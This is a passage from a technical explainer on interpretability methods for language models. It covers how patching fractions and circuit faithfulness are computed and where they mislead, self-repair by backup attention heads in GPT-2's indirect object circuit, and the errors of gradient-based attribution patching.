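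Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference but regard KL divergence as a reasonable choice for finding circuits. KL divergence doesn't require choosing an alternative answer, which helps when a behaviour has no obvious one. But it includes every change in the output, even changes unrelated to the behaviour. It is also infinite if the patched model gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability in the clean model. Rounding on a computer can produce such zeros, although in theory softmax never does. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports infinite values for Pythia-160M even with 64-bit numbers.

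### Below 0 and above 1

The fraction recovered is negative if the patch moves the metric away from its clean value, as restoring head 11.10 does, and exceeds 1 if the patch overshoots the clean value. Small overshoots are fairly common. For example, the four heads that Zhang and Nanda restored together recovered 1.04 of the gap.

Larger values arise when components have opposing effects. Suppose one group of heads adds 10 logits to the gap, another subtracts 9, and the two effects are additive. The gap is then 1 logit, and the groups' fractions are 10 and −9. It is correct to write that the first group accounts for 1,000% of the behaviour, but giving the two effects (10 and −9 logits) and the gap (1 logit) is more informative.

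### Averaging over prompts

To get one fraction for a set of prompts, we can average the fractions for each prompt (the mean of ratios) or divide the total recovered by the total gap (the ratio of means). Suppose two prompts have gaps of 8 and 0.1 logits, and patching a head recovers 4 and −0.3 logits. The fractions are 0.5 and −3, so the mean of ratios is −1.25, and by this measure the head seriously harms the behaviour. The ratio of means is 3.7/8.1, or about 0.46, which makes it appear that the head supplies nearly half the behaviour.

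Write $e_i$ for the effect on prompt $i$, $g_i$ for the gap and $f_i = e_i/g_i$. The ratio of means is a weighted average of the separate fractions:

$$\frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i g_i} = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}\, f_i$$

Each prompt's weight is proportional to its gap, so the second prompt in the example has a weight of 1.2%. The mean of ratios gives it a weight of 50%, although the model hardly shows the behaviour on it and the head moved the metric by only 0.3 logits.

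The ratio of means is usually the better choice, but it gives more weight to prompts with large gaps. If 90 prompts have a gap of 1 and 10 prompts have a gap of 20, the 10 prompts carry 69% of the weight. A head that affects only those 10 will look as if it matters to the behaviour in general. Breaking the results down by template or by size of gap would reveal this.

### Faithfulness of a circuit

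The same ratio applies to a set of components. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher gives the model the clean prompt, replaces the outputs of everything outside the circuit with their corrupted values, and records the metric. With $m(C)$ for this reading, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An empty circuit has a faithfulness of 0 and the full model has a faithfulness of 1. Some papers don't subtract the corrupted baseline. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, and reported that their circuit for the indirect object task reached 87%. Leaving out the baseline makes little difference if it is near zero, as it should be when unrelated names replace the originals, but it matters if the corruption reverses the answer. If the logit difference is 4 for the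 full model, 3 for the circuit and −4 for the corrupted prompt, the simple ratio is 0.75 and the faithfulness is 0.875. Unlike faithfulness, the simple ratio also changes when the same constant is added to all three logit differences.

The 87% figure depends heavily on the test procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for Wang and colleagues' circuit, for example by ablating edges, the connections between pairs of components. Ablating an edge changes what one later component reads from an earlier one, while all other components still read the earlier component's original output.

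| Change to the test | Result for the indirect object circuit |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled outputs instead of means | Lower, clearly so for heads but not for edges |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Test sentences that name the subject first | Higher than for the opposite order |
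| Average the prompts' percentages instead of dividing averages | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the test that best fits their hypothesis. The median score under that test was well over 100%, a result Miller and colleagues find especially worrying.

A toy model shows why the choice between ablation procedures can't be settled in general. Researchers compiled this tiny transformer from a program instead of training it. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge seems unnecessary under resampling, which replaces this information with an identical copy, but turns out to be essential under zero ablation, which destroys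 it. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. In an earlier evaluation, three circuit-finding algorithms appeared to make errors on this model because they used resampling, while the evaluation took the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation procedure for the algorithms and the reference circuit, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

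The baseline depends on the replacement too. In another of their tests, Pythia-2.8B had to say which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With mean ablation of the entire model, accuracy was roughly 33%, which is chance. With resampling it was 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport. If the full model scores 100% and a circuit scores 40%, the circuit recovers about 10% of the behaviour by the first baseline and 40% by the second.

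Researchers also disagree about what to make of a faithfulness above 1. *MIB* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits, uses two scores. Both cover circuits of every size, from none of the model's edges to all of them, with $k$ for the proportion included:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - F(C_k)\right| dk$$

A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) is better, so overshooting the full model improves the score. The best CMD (circuit-model distance) is 0, and overshooting is as bad as falling short by the same amount. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at almost every size and another's stay at 0.9, the first method has a better CPR (about 1.3 against 0.9) but a worse CMD (about 0.3 against 0.1). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that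 make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does in producing a behaviour, including unwanted behaviours.

CMD is the closer fit to localisation, but it can penalise a method for accurate results. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method which correctly finds strong harmful components will include them in its circuits, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD. Researchers still use CMD, for example to compare methods on Llama 3.1 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

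### Why single prompts give extreme scores

Miller and colleagues also looked at the scores on individual prompts. For the indirect object circuit, the interquartile range was as wide as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the prompts. They think a circuit's average may be near 100% partly because very high scores offset very low ones.

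Wu and colleagues take a milder view of the extreme scores and attribute most of them to the ratio itself. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, with clean prompts such as "The books from the teachers" and corrupted ones such as "The book from the teachers". The metric was the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs. They used a new gradient method to find a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit was a compromise between prompts, and measured unfaithfulness:

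$$U(C) = \left|1 - F(C)\right|$$

For one prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit, although one would expect larger circuits to be closer to the full model. The score compares the circuit with the model on a single input, where a small circuit can match the model by coincidence even if it differs on others. Wu and colleagues therefore also report a pessimistic score, the worst unfaithfulness at the chosen size or any larger one.

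A score of 80 is possible only if the gap is tiny. The numerator of $U$ is the difference between the circuit's reading and the model's reading on the clean prompt. Each reading is a difference of two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the numerator can't exceed 2. The gap on this prompt was therefore at most about 2/80, or 0.025, which means the model hardly distinguished the two sentences.

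As one would expect from this, Wu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness tended to be worse on prompts with smaller gaps, while the absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts with larger gaps.

The small denominator is only part of the explanation, because the ratio would stay the same if the circuit's error shrank in proportion to the gap. Wu and colleagues found that the error shrinks more slowly than the gap. The most important edges contributed much more on prompts with large gaps than on prompts with small ones, while the many minor edges contributed only slightly more. They call this selective contribution scaling. An invented example shows how it produces bad scores. On one prompt, the edges in the circuit contribute 6 logits and all other edges together contribute −0.5, for a gap of 5.5. On another, the circuit's edges contribute 0.6 and the others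 still contribute −0.5, for a gap of 0.1. If contributions simply add up, the circuit has an error of 0.5 logits on both prompts, but its faithfulness is 1.09 on the first and 6 on the second.

The evidence is rank correlations on three tasks, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Most are in the same direction, but many aren't statistically significant, partly because some circuits were so faithful that there was little variation to explain. The explanation is convincing for scores like 80, but less so for Miller and colleagues' other finding, since a few prompts with tiny gaps wouldn't produce an interquartile range of 50 points. One would have to look at the errors in logits to find out whether that spread matters.

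Wu and colleagues also argue for summing over prompts before dividing. Most methods for finding circuits score each edge by its average effect over all prompts, so the resulting circuit explains the summed behaviour, and it makes sense to judge it on that. Summing first also makes the score less sensitive to errors on prompts where the model barely shows the behaviour. However, the sum should cover only prompts that belong together, because Wu and colleagues found that different templates tend to activate different circuits.

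### The proportion mediated

Epidemiologists and psychologists have used a similar ratio for decades, and its failures are well documented. They ask how much of the effect of $X$ on an outcome $Y$ passes through an intermediate variable $M$, the mediator. In the simplest model, leaving out constants and random error,

$$M = aX, \qquad Y = c'X + bM$$

A change of one unit in $X$ changes $Y$ by $c'$ directly and by $ab$ through the mediator. The proportion mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect:

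$$\text{PM} = \frac{ab}{ab + c'}$$

In a patching experiment, the change of prompt plays the part of $X$, the component is the mediator, and the behaviour metric is $Y$.

The ratio works well if the total effect is large and both routes change the outcome in the same direction. *Mediation analysis of gestational age, congenital heart defects, and infant birth-weight* estimated that a heart defect lowers birth weight by 279 grams in total, with 113 grams (40.5%) of this due to earlier birth. Three methods of computing a 95% confidence interval for the proportion gave similar results, and the widest interval was 32.2% to 48.8%.

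When the total effect is small, the fraction can be close to meaningless. In *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*, the estimated proportion mediated for one liver enzyme was 38.1%, with a 95% interval from −65.6% to 77.1%. Dividing the estimated indirect effect (−0.0033) by the estimated total effect (−0.0019) gives 174%. The 38.1% is instead a summary of ratios computed separately for each of many simulated draws, and those ratios had a standard deviation of 2,210%.

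*Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* (Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2017) is the main statistical study. It simulated 320 combinations of sample size and effect strength for the single-mediator model, with 1,000 repetitions of each. The proportion mediated was more biased and less stable than measures that divide the indirect effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which doesn't approach zero when the total effect does. The paper also cites earlier simulations by MacKinnon, Warsi and Dwyer, which found that the proportion needs a sample of about 500 to be unbiased. When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, the proportion can be negative or greater than 1 even if every estimate is exact, so more data doesn't help. The mediation analysis package *manymome* computes the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign.

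An epidemiologist has to estimate the total effect from noisy data, whereas a researcher studying a language model can measure the gap on a given prompt almost exactly, with two forward passes. The figure of 500 therefore can't be used to decide how many prompts a patching experiment needs. But small denominators and mixed signs still cause problems, because those problems come from the division itself.

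### How to report a fraction

A paper that reports a fraction should also give its numerator and denominator. A head that recovers 3.2 of 8 logits and one that recovers 0.04 of 0.1 logits both recover 40%, but only the first effect is large. The paper should also state the metric, the replacement activation, and whether the corrupted baseline was subtracted in computing the ratio. If some components help and others hurt, separate totals for the two groups are more useful than a net figure.

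With many prompts, researchers should sum the effects and sum the gaps before dividing one total by the other. They should also combine values before dividing when they estimate uncertainty. *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* used the bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on many random resamples of the data. Ratios computed within each resample were unstable, so the analysis averaged the indirect and total effects across all resamples before dividing. To show how prompts differ, a researcher can plot each prompt's effect against its gap, both in logits, so that prompts with tiny gaps don't dominate. If the summed gap is close to zero, it is better to report the effect in logits with a confidence interval instead of a fraction. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, gives similar advice for the proportion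 mediated when the underlying effects are small.

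## Direct effects, total effects and compensation by later layers

The measured effect of ablating a head combines the loss of what the head added directly to the logits with the resulting change in what later layers add. These two parts often have opposite signs, so ablating a head can reduce performance only slightly even when the head directly adds a lot to the correct answer's logit.

### Two measures of one component

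McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two parts with definitions from causal inference. Let $a$ be a component's output on a prompt and $\tilde{a}$ its replacement. Let $L(a)$ be the outputs of all later components, which depend on $a$, and $m(a, L(a))$ the behaviour metric. Then

$$\text{total effect} = m(\tilde{a}, L(\tilde{a})) - m(a, L(a))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = m(\tilde{a}, L(a)) - m(a, L(a))$$

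The total effect of replacing a component's output includes the changes this causes in later components. To measure the direct effect, the researcher holds those later components at their original outputs. Ordinary ablation and activation patching measure the total effect, though papers don't always distinguish the two terms. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that activation patching measures a component's direct effect, which is true only if everything after the component stays frozen.

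Only outputs at the last token position can directly affect the prediction, because anything written at an earlier position has to pass through a later attention head first. A head that acts at the second "John" therefore has a direct effect of zero, even if the task depends on it.

### Direct logit attribution

Researchers usually estimate direct effects without intervening at all. To get logits from the summed outputs at the last position, the model divides the sum by a scale $\sigma$, which grows with the length of the vector, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$, and takes the dot product with one direction $w$ per vocabulary token. If we hold $\sigma$ at its value in the clean forward pass, the logit difference is linear in the outputs, and each component $c$ has its own share:

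$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(g \odot c)\cdot(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})$$

Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes the dot product of a component's output with the logit-difference direction and divides it by the final normalisation's scale, $\sigma$. If the dot product for a head is 20 and $\sigma$ is 10, the head contributes 2 logits. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean of the vector, but that step is linear, so the contributions still add up to the logit difference, apart from constant terms. With $\sigma$ fixed, the direct effect of zero-ablating component $c$ is exactly $-\text{DLA}(c)$. If the output is replaced with something other than zero, the direct effect is the replacement's own contribution minus $\text{DLA}(c)$.

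One forward pass gives every component's share, but the method assigns no share to a head whose output matters only because other heads use it. It counts a head's full contribution even if a later MLP block cancels most of it, and it ignores the change in $\sigma$ that an ablation would cause. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) add in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, and argue that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

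### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure what one head contributes to another. The researcher chooses a sender, such as head 7.9, and a receiver, such as the query of head 9.9. A head compares its query vector with a key at each position to set its attention weights. In the corrupted prompt, three unrelated names replace John, Mary and John.

1. The researcher gives the model the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, and stores the outputs of all heads from both.
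2. The researcher gives the model the clean prompt again, replaces the output of head 7.9 with its corrupted value, and freezes every other head at its clean output. The MLP blocks and normalisation layers recompute. The researcher records the query that head 9.9 would form from the resulting stream.
3. The researcher gives the model the clean prompt once more, overwrites only the query of head 9.9 with the recorded one, and lets everything after it react. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the path from 7.9 to 9.9.

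Freezing the other heads in step 2 prevents head 7.9 from affecting the receiver through heads in layer 8. If the receiver is the final residual stream instead of another head, the procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. However, the procedure recomputes the MLP blocks, so Wang and colleagues' direct effect includes paths through them, while McGrath and colleagues' definition excludes those paths. This difference alone can lead two papers to report different "direct effects" for the same head.

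*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later formalized and generalized the procedure. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the formalism covers any number of paths and treats the network as an arbitrary computational graph.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the indirect object task backwards through GPT-2 small. They started with the heads that write directly to the logits, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on. The table lists the 26 heads they found, for the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

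| Class | Heads | What they do | How the search found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy it to the output | Patching their path to the logits lowers the logit difference |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit | Patching their path to the logits raises the logit difference |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the last position to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John | Paths to the name movers' queries |
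| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition | Paths to the S-inhibition heads' values (0.1, 3.0) and keys (0.10) |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" | Paths to the S-inhibition heads' values (5.5, 6.9) and keys (5.8, 5.9) |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it | Paths to the induction heads' keys |
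| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are gone | Paths to the logits, after ablation of the name movers |

Path patching only shows that a head matters to a receiver, so Wang and colleagues ran separate tests of what each class of head does. For the name movers, they took the residual stream at a name and passed it through the head's weights as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the output, and the name was in the top five 98% of the time. It is unclear why a model would have heads that work against the right answer, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident, which limits the loss when it is wrong.

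They also worked out what the S-inhibition heads transmit. One possible signal is the repeated name itself, and another is the position where it first occurred. They patched in outputs from sentences that kept, reversed or randomised these signals, and found that a simple sum described the results to within 7% of the original logit difference on average:

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

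Ordinary patching doesn't recover all of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda's patching experiments missed several of its heads, and they concluded that finding the whole circuit takes both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any copies, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors. The negative name movers had also become less negative, and one of them, head 10.7, now favoured the right answer. Wang and colleagues kept the eight strongest new contributors that didn't belong to another class, using an admittedly arbitrary threshold of 2%. Only four of these behave much like the original name movers.

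A faithfulness test would have missed the backup heads. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 logits of the full model, whereas the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. The simpler circuit fails only when researchers remove the same heads from both it and the model, because the model can still do the task without its name movers and the circuit can't. Even the 26-head circuit fails a harder version of this test. A search for the most revealing heads to remove found sets that left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56.

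Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same takeover. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise kept the model working, they removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference dropped by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups do part of the repair. But the freeze removed about 1.1 logits of direct contribution and lowered the logit difference by only about half that much, which suggests that other components made up some of the loss.

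### A head worth 2 logits whose ablation costs 0.5

Suppose a head directly contributes 2 logits to a logit difference of 3.5. Later layers contain a backup head and a head that suppresses whichever name has the higher logit.

| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ablated head | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Backup head | 0.3 | 1.1 | +0.8 |
| Suppressing head | −0.9 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
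| Everything else, rescaled by the final normalisation | 2.1 | 2.2 | +0.1 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

The ablation has a direct effect of −2 logits and a total effect of −0.5. The difference of 1.5 logits is compensation, which most papers call self-repair. If the researcher repeats the ablation with the later components and the normalisation scale frozen, the logit difference falls by 2 logits.

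A small ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a component is unused. In the intact model this head supplies more than half of the logit difference, yet the model can do nearly as well without it. Similarly, small effects from ablating components one at a time don't show that the group is unused. Wang and colleagues could ablate any single MLP block after the first without much harm, but ablating all of them together lowered the average logit difference to −1.1.

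The two largest rows of compensation also need to be interpreted differently. The backup head does work after the ablation that it wasn't doing before, so the total effect understates what the ablated head was doing. The suppressing head was already cancelling part of the ablated head's output in the intact model. To that extent, the direct effect of 2 logits overstates what the ablated head achieved, and the total effect is the fairer measure. We can't distinguish these cases from the direct and total effects alone, so we have to look at how each later component changed.

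### Compensation in Chinchilla

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer's attention output or MLP output at a time, substituting outputs from 15 other prompts. They measured the logit of the model's top token relative to the average logit, and recorded every layer's direct contribution before and after each ablation.

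For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would have done, even though ablation may also break later layers. In one example, ablating the attention of layer 18 made the attention of layer 20 contribute substantially more. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also compensated by lowering it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

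Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logits. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response. By that depth, nearly all of the response came from MLP blocks suppressing less.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. The model in this experiment was trained without dropout and still showed compensation, so dropout can't be necessary for it, although it may have contributed in GPT-2.

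### Single heads on ordinary text

Chinchilla's result concerned whole layers and one type of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the training data for Pythia-1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token:

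$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. For the head in the table above, this gives $-0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$. Rushing and Nanda concentrated on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct contribution was largest, because most heads do little on most tokens.

Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models compensated, on average, for the loss of many heads in their later layers. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better after losing a head that had been helping. For some heads with sizeable direct contributions, the contribution was not clearly related to how much ablation hurt the model. Rushing and Nanda therefore decline to give one figure for how much models compensate, and the 70% from Chinchilla shouldn't be applied to single heads.

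Even heads in the last layer of Pythia models showed compensation. There, attention and MLP read the stream in parallel, so nothing follows a last-layer head except the final normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation scales before and after the ablation, the change for such a head is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream vector. $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when outputs from unrelated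 text replaced the head's own, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat this as a rough indication, partly because they had to clip each token's fraction to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the compensation, which is a different quantity. For example, if compensation restored 60% of a direct effect in total and normalisation restored 30%, normalisation would account for half of the compensation.

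The other mechanism they identified is anti-erasure, in which neurons in a late MLP block stop cancelling the head's output once the head is removed. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron alone compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active on more than 16% of tokens.

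### Does ablation create the compensation?

Rushing and Nanda warn that much of what looks like repair could be an accident of ablation, which can produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training. The normalisation effect is clearly accidental, since no part of the model responds to the missing component. They advise against zero ablation, which disturbs the normalisation scale most, and suggest freezing the normalisation or patching paths instead of whole components.

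The objection doesn't explain the backup name movers. Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also move names on ordinary text, with no ablation. In the indirect object task, the heads start moving names if they receive the residual stream that the regular name movers read. This fits the iterative inference hypothesis, that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects its remaining errors. A later head would then do a job only if no earlier head had done it. Rushing and Nanda call the idea speculative, and they have the impression that later layers don't compensate for the loss of induction heads and previous token heads, which do similar work on all kinds of text.

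Gong and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They ranked heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew once the name movers were gone. A documented backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. They then removed other sets of three heads, chosen to disturb the output and harm the task about as much as removing the name movers did. Backups now ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, where chance is 50%, so they respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. When they froze the normalisation, the effects of ablating the backups still grew about 80% as much as before, and the ranking improved to 98%.

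The evidence is more limited outside GPT-2. Gong and colleagues used the method to add heads to induction-head circuits in eight other models. The added heads did better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* reports compensation between individual attention scores in Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

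Ahmad and colleagues accept that the response is real but deny that anything is held in reserve. In four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carry over half of the model's ability to judge a statement true or false. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (intact) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). If a later unit were a dormant backup, its contribution should stay flat until the signal is weak and then rise. They found a straight line instead:

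$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A unit with $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -2$ contributes −1.5 in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is neutral. A researcher running an ablation study would measure an increase of 2 and call it repair, although the unit followed the same rule in both cases. Of 81 later units, 52 had reliably negative slopes like this one and 16 had positive slopes. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. That is far below 30%, but the experiment replaced one natural value with another, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as deletion does.

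In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. This supports a graded response, and Gong and colleagues also saw the backups' contribution grow with each name mover removed. The negative slopes are weaker evidence that the backups oppose the answer in the intact model, because a contribution can have a negative slope and still be positive throughout. Gong and colleagues measured a direct contribution of 0.57 from the backups before any ablation. The other evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, on units that Ahmad and colleagues selected because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

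Compensation can change with training. In what they call an initial investigation, Chhabra and colleagues found that compensation for head 9.9 grew during fine-tuning. Suppose a head's direct contribution doubles from 2 to 4 logits during training, while compensation rises from 1.5 to 3.5. Ablating the head lowers the output by 0.5 logits in both the earlier and later models, so comparing ablation effects would show no difference.

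## Estimating effects with gradients

Exact activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component on every pair of prompts. Testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes little compute, but the compute needed grows quickly with larger models, longer prompts and smaller components. Patching every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Researchers therefore often estimate effects from gradients, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all components.

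### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the model as if it were linear near the corrupted prompt. Write $m(a)$ for the behaviour metric on the corrupted prompt when the component outputs $a$. For small changes in $a$, the metric stays close to its tangent, so

$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\nabla m(a_{\text{corr}})$$

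The left side is the exact effect of denoising. The right side is the attribution patching estimate, a first-order Taylor approximation. The gradient $\nabla m$ has one entry for each number in the component's output, which is the rate at which the metric rises with that number. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, and patching would raise the first by 0.5 and lower the second by 0.2. If the metric rises by 2 logits per unit of the first and 1 logit per unit of the second, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 logits.

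The procedure has three steps:

1. The researcher gives the model the clean prompt and stores every component's output.
2. The researcher gives the model the corrupted prompt, stores the outputs again and computes the metric.
3. A backward pass from the metric computes its gradient with respect to every stored output. Training uses the same algorithm to get gradients for the weights.

Each estimate then takes one subtraction and one dot product. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, however many components there are. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speedup for the GPT-2 XL example.

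The gradient includes every route from the component to the output, so this estimates the total effect, including compensation. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean prompt instead, which estimates the effect of noising. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream.

### Saturation

The tangent can give a poor estimate of the effect if the metric stops changing partway through the patch. For example, suppose the metric is $m(a) = \min(a, 1)$, with $a = 0$ on the corrupted prompt and $a = 3$ on the clean one. The metric rises from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1.

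| Where the researcher takes the gradient | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt, $a = 0$ | 1 | 3 |
| Clean prompt, $a = 3$ | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all values from 0 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Attention weights saturate in a similar way. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, a small change to its query hardly affects the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. A patch that replaces the whole query may still shift the attention to other words.

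The last row of the table uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path between the two activations:

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla m\big(a_{\text{corr}} + \alpha\,(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\big)\,d\alpha$$

If only this component changes and later layers respond normally, the result is exact, because integrating a function's gradient gives its total change. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by sampling the gradient at a few points. With five points, at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, two of the five gradients are 1 and the estimate is 1.2. The method also loses much of the speed gained by using gradients, because every component needs its own path.

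### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the mean absolute error was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects on the indirect object task, and 42% to 69% on factual recall. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11, a previous token head in the indirect object circuit, by a factor of 4.4. It ranked the head 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th.

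To find the source of these errors, Zhang and Wang took the Taylor expansion one term further. With $\delta$ for the change in activation,

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where the Hessian $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. They found that this curvature comes mainly from the layers after the component. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. A second backward pass computes the quadratic term, so a researcher can add it to the estimate. In Llama-3.1-8B on the indirect object task, this lowered the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and dividing the patch into five smaller steps lowered it to 3.5%.

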